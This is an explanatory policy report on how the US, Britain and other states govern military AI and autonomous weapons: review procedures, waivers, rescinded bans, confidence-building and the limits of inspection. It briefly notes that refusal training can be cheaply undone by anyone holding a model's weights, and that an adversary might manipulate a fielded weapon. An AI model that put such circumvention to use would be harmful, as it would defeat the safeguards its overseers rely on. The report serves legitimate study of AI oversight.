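| Germany | Lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control | Use weapons with some human control | Coalition agreement of 2021; that government has left office |
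| Japan | Developing fully autonomous lethal weapons | Develop weapons with human involvement | Statements at UN talks; no known withdrawal |
| China | Weapons that combine five features, including indiscriminate effects and no way to stop them | Use a weapon that lacks any one of the features | Diplomatic paper of 2022; no known withdrawal |

The United States has no comparable refusal, since Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

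A commander could send a drone over the farming district for an hour to destroy any rocket launcher it finds. If the drone spots the lorry under the trees and attacks, it has chosen the target by itself, yet none of the refusals clearly forbids this. France could accept the drone because a commander chose the area and the type of target. China could accept it if the operator could call it back, and Japan could if launching it counts as human involvement. Britain would have to decide whether limits set an hour earlier were appropriate in a place full of farm vehicles.

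This drone would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the definition in the UN expert group's September 2026 report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on that text. A state can accept the definition and still keep weapons that meet it.

These refusals also leave decision support alone, since an operator who approves each strike has formally decided to kill.

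### Nine forbidden uses in the US framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) listed nine things that agencies must not use AI to do. It was released on 24 October 2024 as a companion to NSM-25, which President Biden signed the same day. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, the computer systems that the US government uses for intelligence, military command and similar work, while Directive 3000.09 continued to govern weapons.

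The last column of the table shows what remained in White House policy after President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in June 2026. Existing law applied throughout.

| Forbidden purpose | What would make the use acceptable | What NSPM-11 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercise their legal rights | Nothing | A ban on unlawful or unauthorised surveillance |
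| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Nothing | A ban on censoring free speech |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits | Nothing | A general duty to respect civil liberties |
| Detecting a person's emotional state | A lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff | Nothing specific |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits solely from biometric data | Nothing | Nothing specific |
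| Estimating civilian harm before an attack | Rigorous testing, and oversight by trained staff who are responsible for the estimate | A general duty to test AI |
| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | A person makes the final decision | Nothing specific |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI | A clear warning to the reader | Nothing specific |
| Removing the human from critical nuclear actions | Nothing | Nothing specific |

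Five of the nine bans had no exception, but two of those covered only "unlawful" acts, which agencies already had no right to commit. The word "solely" limited the bans on tracking people and on inferring traits from biometric data. An agency could not infer a traveller's religion from a photograph alone, but the ban did not expressly stop it from combining the photograph with the traveller's name and flight history. The nuclear ban was the firmest of the five because it had neither qualification.

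Only two of the bans, those on estimating civilian harm and on determining immigration status, made an exception for human review. Software could still do much of the immigration work, since a program could recommend a refusal and an official could sign it. The framework required extra checks on such programs if they significantly influenced the result.

The ban on automating estimates of civilian harm applied directly to the targeting chain. An American force in the farming district would have needed to test its casualty software for this use throughout the software's life and make trained staff responsible for each estimate. Those staff had to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the framework, like Directive 3000.09, did not specify how much time they should have for review.

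For intelligence reports, a warning was enough, and no person had to check the text. The summary of the port calls would have needed a label if it was based solely on AI. But if an analyst had read and approved it without listening to the recordings, the agency could have argued that it was no longer based solely on AI and left the label off. The minister would then have received a less reliable signal than if nobody had reviewed the summary.

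All nine bans also applied only if an agency had the forbidden "intent or purpose". If officials bought software to find smugglers and it mostly flagged people who had attended protests, the ban on tracking would not clearly have applied unless they had intended that result.

### Uses that needed extra checks

Besides its bans, the framework set rules for "high-impact" uses, including any in which AI is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger people's rights or safety. One example was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat to inform action that could affect their safety. An American equivalent of Israel's Lavender system would almost certainly have counted as high-impact.

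Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following minimum practices for these uses. They had to test each system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have an independent reviewer evaluate it. They also had to train operators in its weaknesses, reduce automation bias and make clear who was accountable. They could not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

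An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, for example if a practice would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the head of the department and the White House within three days. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers every year.

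The nine bans had no such procedure, so an agency head could not suspend one in an emergency. Agency heads could add bans, but had to publish them unless they were classified. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains that changing the framework itself required a meeting of the deputies committee of the National Security Council, the body that had issued it. People whom an agency had wrongly tracked or classified could not sue under the framework, because it created no enforceable rights. NSPM-11 doesn't create any either.

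### How NSPM-11 removed the list

President Trump withdrew the whole list on 5 June 2026 with a single sentence that "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The framework is clearly part of that guidance, since officials wrote it to carry out a section of NSM-25. The withdrawal also ended the framework's instruction that agencies' military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the political declaration of November 2023. That instruction had given the declaration, which is not legally binding, some force inside the US government.

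The old rules ended at once, but the replacement policy was not due until 3 September, and it is unclear whether officials have issued it. Trump told them to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, which require extra checks for high-impact uses but contain no comparable list of bans. If officials follow those rules, some of the minimum practices could return without the nine prohibitions. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, so some restrictions may not be public.

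The accountability clause in NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties and bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Another clause requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to having a human on the loop than to requiring a person to approve each action.

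Besides withdrawing its own list of forbidden uses, the government made it riskier for suppliers to set such limits. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, reads this as aimed at firms that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Anthropic, for example, had refused to let the Pentagon use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

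The privacy group EPIC considers the loss serious. It argues that the old framework gave agencies concrete steps for protecting rights, while most of NSPM-11 works against the rights it mentions.

Nguyen and Horowitz, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, give separate, less critical assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, sees more continuity than change. He thinks making commanders responsible for AI is the right approach and consistent with Biden's policy, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

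Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, believes the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. But it leaves open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

Horowitz is right that both presidents made people accountable, but the framework also required specific steps that an inspector could check before anything went wrong. An inspector could ask for the tests behind a casualty estimate or look for the warning on an intelligence report, and it was a breach if either was missing. NSPM-11 holds a commander responsible if something goes wrong, but it requires far fewer such steps until new rules exist.

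### The US nuclear pledges that survive

NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the framework that told agencies to keep a human in the loop for critical nuclear actions, but the other American promises are in separate texts.

The joint pledge with France and Britain survives, and the Trump administration has repeated it. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) refers to the joint statement for the American position on several of the nuclear resolutions. The understanding with Xi also never depended on NSM-25, though Biden reached it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used almost the same words as the framework, but it too dates from the Biden administration, and current officials can replace it at any time.

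The policy in the 2024 defence act is the most durable of these commitments, because only Congress can repeal it. It is narrower than the joint pledge with France and Britain, since it deals mainly with the weapons, the orders and the people who carry them out. The promise that people will also take part in judging whether an attack is real now rests mainly on that pledge. If the United States let software alone make that judgement, it would break the pledge but arguably not US law.

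## How a published principle becomes a procedure

A principle starts to affect a weapon when a particular official has to check something before the project can continue. The United States requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise these rules by 3 September 2026, but no published document shows that it had done so by early December. Britain's rules cover AI in general, but no law requires the Ministry of Defence to tell Parliament when it makes an exception.

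### The American steps

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The table shows how the department puts the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into practice.

| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directive | The standard for human judgement and the Pentagon's five AI principles | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The full text |
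| Responsible officials | Duties to design, test and review weapons | The directive assigns the duties to named posts | The posts and their duties |
| Procurement | Requirements for controls, displays and auditable data | The service that wants the weapon | The general requirements |
| Testing | Trials in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon | The service runs the trials; a separate testing office approves plans for major programmes | The standards, but seldom the results |
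| Legal review | The weapon the service plans to buy or modify | The service arranges it with the Pentagon's general counsel | The duty to hold a review |
| Senior approval | Evidence on seven points before development and seven before fielding | Three senior officials each time | The criteria |
| Waiver | A request based on urgent military need | The Deputy Secretary | Nothing automatically |
| Report to Congress | The reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration | The Secretary has to send it | Nothing automatically |

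### A drone goes through the senior review

The drone that searches the farming district for an hour and destroys any rocket launcher it finds would need both approvals, because it selects its own targets. The military service that wants the drone applies to the under secretary for policy. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon, including lawyers and testing experts, can advise the service before it applies and support the reviewers, but it has no vote.

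The first review comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design lets a commander exercise judgement over the drone's use, that the drone will keep to the intended time and area, and that the way it chooses targets accounts for the risk to other things, such as farm lorries. They also look at its protection against failures, the test plans, the plans for following the AI principles and a preliminary legal review.

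Before the drone enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official as a reviewer, and the three reviewers now require results, not just plans. They look for completed tests, a full legal review, trained operators and a system for detecting when conditions have changed. The military service must also have shown that it can quickly reprogram the drone if it behaves in unintended ways.

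The directive requires the tests to give "sufficient confidence" and the service to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but it sets no pass mark for the tests. It adds that reducing unintended attacks does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking anything. It leaves any minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to work that the research under secretary oversees.

The lower the error rate officials will accept, the more testing the drone needs. If they will accept one wrong attack in 100, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. After 30 trials without an error, they could rule out only an error rate above roughly 10%. The trials would also have to match the conditions in which the army will use the drone.

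An approved drone needs another senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Sending the drone into a town would probably require a new review. A software update may need only further testing, so whoever judges whether a change is substantial also decides whether it gets a senior review. Such judgments could be frequent if weapons use commercial models, since the Pentagon wants new ones within 30 days of their public release.

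The first review also comes fairly late, because formal development starts only after the early stages of design. Until then, a service can experiment with the drone on a test range without senior approval. But it cannot avoid review by calling a drone it sends to war a prototype, because any operational use counts as fielding under the directive, however the service bought the drone.

### Weapons that need no senior review

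Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the designers intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is very fast or involves many missiles at once;
- supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
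- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some kinds of jamming.

Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that purchasing rules require officials to record, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon is exempt. An inspector with access to the files could therefore check a military service's reasoning.

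The semi-autonomous exemption gives military services the most discretion because it depends on how they intend to use the weapon. The drone could come with the software to choose targets, and the army could instruct operators to select each target themselves. According to Just Security, policy alone keeps some weapons that can act autonomously in the semi-autonomous category. A commander would need specific approval to use the drone's full abilities. The safeguard is then an instruction that people have to follow under fire, whereas a drone without the software could not attack by itself whatever its operator did.

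### Waivers and what Congress learns

In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver may last.

In its 2026 defence act, Congress required the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver under Directive 3000.09 or any directive that replaces it (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA). The notice must describe the weapon or technology and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The same section adds legal reviews to the existing yearly report on autonomous weapons.

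Congress learns of a waiver only after the Deputy Secretary has granted it. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review on 1 March and the drone destroyed a lorry on 5 March, the congressional committees might not hear about the waiver until 31 March. They could then ask questions or restrict money for the weapon, but the law does not give them a chance to object before the waiver is granted.

The main notice must be unclassified, though the Secretary can put details in a classified annex. The Secretary does not have to publish either part. Unlike the rescinded NSM-25 framework, section 1061 does not require the Pentagon to publish a yearly count of waivers, so the public may not know how many the Deputy Secretary has granted.

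The wording may also leave a gap. It covers a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, but the Barrier Removal Board that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created in January 2026 has its own power to set aside requirements that are not in statute. If the board used that power to exempt a weapon from the senior review, officials could argue that the exemption was not a waiver under the directive. Congress could close the gap by requiring notice whenever anyone sets aside the directive's requirements.

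### Where disclosure stops

The Pentagon publishes its criteria for approving autonomous weapons but says little about how it has applied them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) appeared nine months after the current version of Directive 3000.09 took effect. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and about specific weapons under review.

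The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that the drone had failed to recognise launchers under camouflage nets would cover its launchers with them. But this does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish how many weapons it had reviewed and how many it had rejected. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding or a formality, or whether the services mostly avoid it through the exemptions.

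Members of Congress can have trouble getting answers too. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or targeting recommendations from decision-support software, from causing attacks on US troops. Gallego also asked what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. The senator wanted replies by 26 June. None had arrived when Gallego spoke to the news site NOTUS about a week after the letter.

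Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator in the loop, and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that work without one. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official gives a misleading account of the policy, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions.

The policy has confused people before. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that many people inside the department believed the original version banned autonomous weapons. Some campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them. The directive is public, so anyone can correct the statement to NOTUS. But the official who made it may also have meant that operators had in practice approved every attack so far. Outsiders would need the Pentagon's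 records to check that.

### The revision due in September 2026

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and required yearly reviews. CSIS notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update had to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also had to fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for rigorous testing and the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

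The 90-day deadline left about 62 working days. The Pentagon's timetable allows 98 working days for a substantive change to a directive, not counting drafting. At that pace, an update begun on the first working day after Trump signed the memorandum would have been ready in late October. The Secretary can order officials to move faster, so the deadline was tight but could be met.

No published document shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, or what it changed. Officials may be late, may have issued a text without releasing it, or may have released it with little publicity. Congress should know which, because US law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. If the Pentagon met the September deadline, the committees should have heard by 3 October. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge a weapon only against the 2023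 version.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was not very concerned about the revision because he expected the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Gallego worries that a hurried update could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An adversary might even manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, hoping the host country would expel US forces.

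Yearly reviews help a policy keep up with new technology, which Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS can make a policy outdated within six months. But a weapon that takes four years to develop could pass its first senior review under one version of the directive and face its second after officials have revised it several times. Designers would find it harder to know what evidence to collect, and outsiders would find it harder to tell which standard a weapon had met.

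The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They have set dates for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress on purchasing powers. None of the milestones in the article concerns the revised directive. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

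### The human-judgment provisions in the 2027 defence bill

Congress could make parts of the directive much harder to change by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to do this in its version of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the wording came from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

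The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. Its text would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and would set several design requirements to meet that standard. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets and send people enough data to monitor it.

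Those records could show why the drone in the farming district classified a lorry as a launcher. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. The repository would help investigators find a pattern if three units each reported that their drones had nearly attacked a tractor.

The bill would also write the senior review into statute, which might put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Another provision would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban is stronger than the statement of policy in the 2025 defence act, which became law in December 2024, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

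According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement. This could matter more for decision support than anything in the directive, because a program that ranks lorries for a commander helps to plan attacks even though it is not a weapon. But the text does not specify what that judgement involves, so an army could still give its analyst 36 seconds for each recommendation and argue that this was appropriate.

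The testing provisions also have a practical weakness. They would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. That office would need money for testers and the 300 trials, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. A subcommittee draft that the committee published had separate sections on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, reporting AI incidents and deploying AI models rapidly. Both chambers therefore wanted to learn about failures. Outside Congress, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust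 guardrails" in the final act.

The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that a compromise version of the bill was ready by 9 December 2026. The Senate committee's provisions on human judgement will take effect only if that version contains them and becomes law. If it leaves them out, the senior review will remain a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself.

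### Britain's rulebook and its responsible officers

Britain applies its five principles through Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. JSPs are rulebooks for the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. JSP 936 covers AI in general, including the software that ranks the lorry third of 40, even though that software isn't a weapon. The same software would not go through the senior review required by the US directive.

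Britain's Ministry of Defence has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how their parts of the organisation follow the rules. Their job is wider than that of Australia's Accountable Officers, who each answer for a particular AI capability. A British officer can notice that two teams have bought similar tools with the same fault, but may know less about how an analyst uses either one. The officer cannot oversee these tools without an up-to-date list of those in use. New Zealand's intelligence agencies were still compiling such a list when their inspector reported in June 2026.

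The public can read JSP 936, the ministry's October 2025 progress report and minutes from its ethics advisers. These documents show how the policy develops, but they are less useful for finding out whether the lorry software passed its tests or how often analysts reject its advice.

Someone who wants to know how often analysts reject the software's advice could make a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The ministry normally has 20 working days to reply, but it has to supply only information it already holds. If no one has recorded the rejections, it does not have to start counting them. It can refuse if disclosure would harm defence and the public interest favours secrecy. It can also refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, so a ministry with scattered records may disclose less than one with a central register, even if both are willing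 to answer.

Parliament can question ministers and hold inquiries, but it has no equivalent of section 1061. If officials let a team skip a step in JSP 936, no statute requires them to tell a parliamentary committee within 30 days. The American law covers far fewer systems, but it requires officials to notify legislators without being asked.

### Procedures for software that only recommends

Much of the practical advice on applying AI principles is about purchasing, because a buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. Goussac and Boulanin of SIPRI urge publishing acceptable error rates. If the army did so, "reliable" could mean that the lorry software finds at least 95 of every 100 launchers in farmland and wrongly flags no more than two of every 100 farm vehicles. A tester could then check whether the software met that standard.

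Software that just meets this standard would still give the analyst many false flags. If the district has ten launchers and 2,000 farm vehicles, the software will flag nine or ten launchers and 40 farm vehicles, so about four flags in five will be wrong. The army should therefore set the error rates together with the number of analysts and the time for each review, and test the software and the people together.

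Updates need a rule too, since a supplier can replace the model after the army has tested it. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Although this requirement has a different purpose, the army could use it to hold back a new version until it passes the tests the old one passed. The same passage bars companies from being able to disable a system the military depends on, so a supplier that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to switch the system off.

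NSPM-11 also gave officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. This order applies to more than weapons, unlike Directive 3000.09, so the methods could cover the lorry software. Officials were to send them to the White House for review and publish them only "where appropriate".

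## Whether disclosure builds trust

Governments often justify publishing their rules on military AI by saying that openness builds trust, but rivals, allies and citizens need different assurances. A rival wants to know whether a state would keep its promises in a war. An ally usually accepts that the state means well and wants to know whether its software works. Citizens have to decide whether to support what their own forces do with AI, mostly without seeing it. Published principles give rivals very little reason for trust but give allies a starting point. Nobody appears to have tested how they affect public trust.

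### Why rivals discount published principles

Political scientists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so that an honest and a dishonest speaker could both make it. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not accept the losses or risks it involves.

Suppose a restrained state gives its analysts six minutes to check each target that software recommends, and an unrestrained state gives them 36 seconds. A rival can't tell which kind of state it faces and gives each a 50% chance. Either kind of state gains 10 points if the rival believes it is restrained, perhaps because the rival then keeps fewer forces on alert. A state loses 1 point by publishing principles, because doing so takes staff time and invites awkward questions.

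If publication convinced the rival, either kind of state would gain 9 points from it, so both would publish. The rival understands this, so it still puts the chance at 50%. Publishing the principles has a small downside, but it is the same for both kinds of state, so the principles work like cheap talk. States may keep publishing them anyway, since silence could look like an admission once everyone else has published.

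Suppose a state can also let foreign inspectors examine a sample of its strike records. A restrained state loses 4 points by doing so, mainly from removing secret details. An unrestrained state loses 15, because it must either let the inspectors find the 36-second reviews or slow its operations to hide them. Only the restrained state gains more than it loses, so a rival that sees a state admit inspectors can conclude that the state is restrained.

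That conclusion depends on the numbers. The last two rows of the table change one number each.

| Case | Restrained state's gain if believed | Unrestrained state's gain if believed | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing principles | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Nothing, because both publish |
| Admitting inspectors | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 | A state that admits them is restrained |
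| Admitting inspectors who would see valuable secrets | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Nothing, because both refuse |
| Admitting inspectors when an unrestrained state gains 20 from being believed | 10 − 4 = 6 | 20 − 15 = 5 | Nothing, because both admit them |

### Making a promise expensive to break

*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), applied this theory to AI. It argued that costly signals can reduce the risk of misunderstanding, though other states may misread them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the report's four categories of cost to examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. It covers this extreme case rather than published principles, but much of its reasoning also applies to ordinary pledges. The examples in the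 table are illustrations.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A leader makes a public pledge | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The state builds an independent testing centre | An aggressive state may pay too |
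| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever it does later | The state pays the centre's staff every year | An aggressive state may pay too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The state deposits assets with a third party | There is little precedent, and the right amount is unclear |

Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a peaceful one, because it can attack later. Requiring a greater sacrifice to send a signal might solve this problem, but the sacrifice may have to be larger than any government would accept.

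Leaders also change, and their aims can change while they are in office. A rival that trusted the American list of forbidden AI uses in October 2024 could have judged President Biden's intentions correctly, but President Trump withdrew the list in one sentence in June 2026. A rival therefore has to judge both whether the current leader is sincere and how hard it would be for the next one to drop the promise.

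Several of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest would make a promise harder to drop, because more people would be able to object. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that set out how an AI model should behave, and require a public process for changing them. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. At least for weapons derived from AI, the Pentagon could stop using a special status that lets it tell only a handful of members of Congress about some secret programmes. None of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might be.

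Reducible costs could be stronger, though they are far from current policy. The United States could, for instance, keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But an American government with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force, or it might be so wealthy from AI that losing them would hardly matter.

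Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases, because a rival that doubts the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage needs less reassurance. They also cite Takei (2025), who concluded from a survey experiment that the political damage from breaking a promise can make assurances credible. But they warn that reassurance can backfire, since rivals might take a change to Directive 3000.09 as a sign that the United States has new AI capabilities. The revision that Trump ordered for September 2026 carries this risk whatever its wording, and secrecy about the changes would leave rivals to guess at them.

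### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The third row of the model, in which both states refuse inspectors, reflects an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of bad intentions, because a restrained state may also have secrets worth protecting.

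States can partly avoid the problem with missiles, which are large, slow to build and visible when they move. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile. They could use the count to check whether the other side was complying, but they learned little from it about how to shoot the missile down.

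To check the software that flags lorries as rocket launchers, an inspector would want to see the confidence threshold, the test results and examples of its mistakes. An enemy could use the same information to hide its launchers. The army could also change the threshold after the inspector left, or run a different copy of the software elsewhere. Checking the hardware would not help much either, because a Patriot battery looks the same in manual mode and in the mode that fires without an operator.

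Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to verify that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Checking the second claim might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Even the first would need repeated checks, because someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

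AI's civilian uses add to the difficulty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest for technologies that look alike in their military and civilian versions and are used throughout an economy or armed force. Inspectors then need very wide access to find a violation, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets. General-purpose AI meets both conditions, since the same model can summarise a supply manual and rank targets.

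Inspecting the human reviewers' work might be easier than inspecting the software. A state could let inspectors choose 50 past strikes and show them when each reviewer opened the video and approved the target, with the location and weapon blacked out. That would distinguish a six-minute review from a 36-second one without revealing the threshold. The rival would still have to trust that the records were complete and unaltered, so they could support the state's promise but not prove that the state had kept it.

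### Confidence-building measures

States can sometimes reduce danger without first deciding whether they trust each other's intentions. A confidence-building measure is a step meant to reduce mistrust between states, such as exchanging policies or announcing tests in advance. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, drew on Cold War examples such as the 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft operating close to each other. They proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles, more openness about how states test military AI, and a commitment to strict human control over nuclear launch decisions.

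Disclosure builds trust best where both sides would lose from an accident, because neither then has much reason to lie. If a navy's drone boat turns away whenever another vessel comes within 500 metres, the navy wants everyone else to know, and other crews can check the claim by watching the boat. A promise about how long analysts spend on each target is harder to trust, because the state may gain from lying and outsiders can't watch the analysts work.

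If a state published its test procedures but not the results, a rival could learn that the state tests its drones against deception and has a way to stop one that fails. The rival could not tell whether the drones had passed, but it might worry less about a malfunction starting a war.

States took up some of these ideas at the third REAIM summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, invites states to share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, and to consider visits to facilities and ways of communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and information sharing and visits are also limited to what each state considers consistent with its national security.

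*Pathways to Action* deals with decision support more directly than most international texts. It calls for such software to support human judgement without replacing it, and lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much people are involved. A state could make that useful to others by publishing how many targets an analyst may review in a shift, though the document does not call for such a figure.

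### Who takes part in the exchanges

The US-led Political Declaration of November 2023 on responsible military use of AI gave states an early way to compare policies. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training against automation bias, and senior oversight of the uses with the most serious consequences. Endorsing states also agree to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures, but each decides what is appropriate. They held a first plenary meeting in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare practice. No state is known to have withdrawn its endorsement.

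*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, traces how support for the REAIM texts has changed. The table also includes the Political Declaration and a later count for the 2026 document.

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
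| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 on the Spanish government's list | Declined | Declined |

Of the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit, 40 had endorsed its outcome by 26 February. An undated list from Spain's Foreign Ministry, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea are missing, so the list leaves out at least one side of most of the rivalries in which reassurance would matter most, including the one between India and Pakistan.

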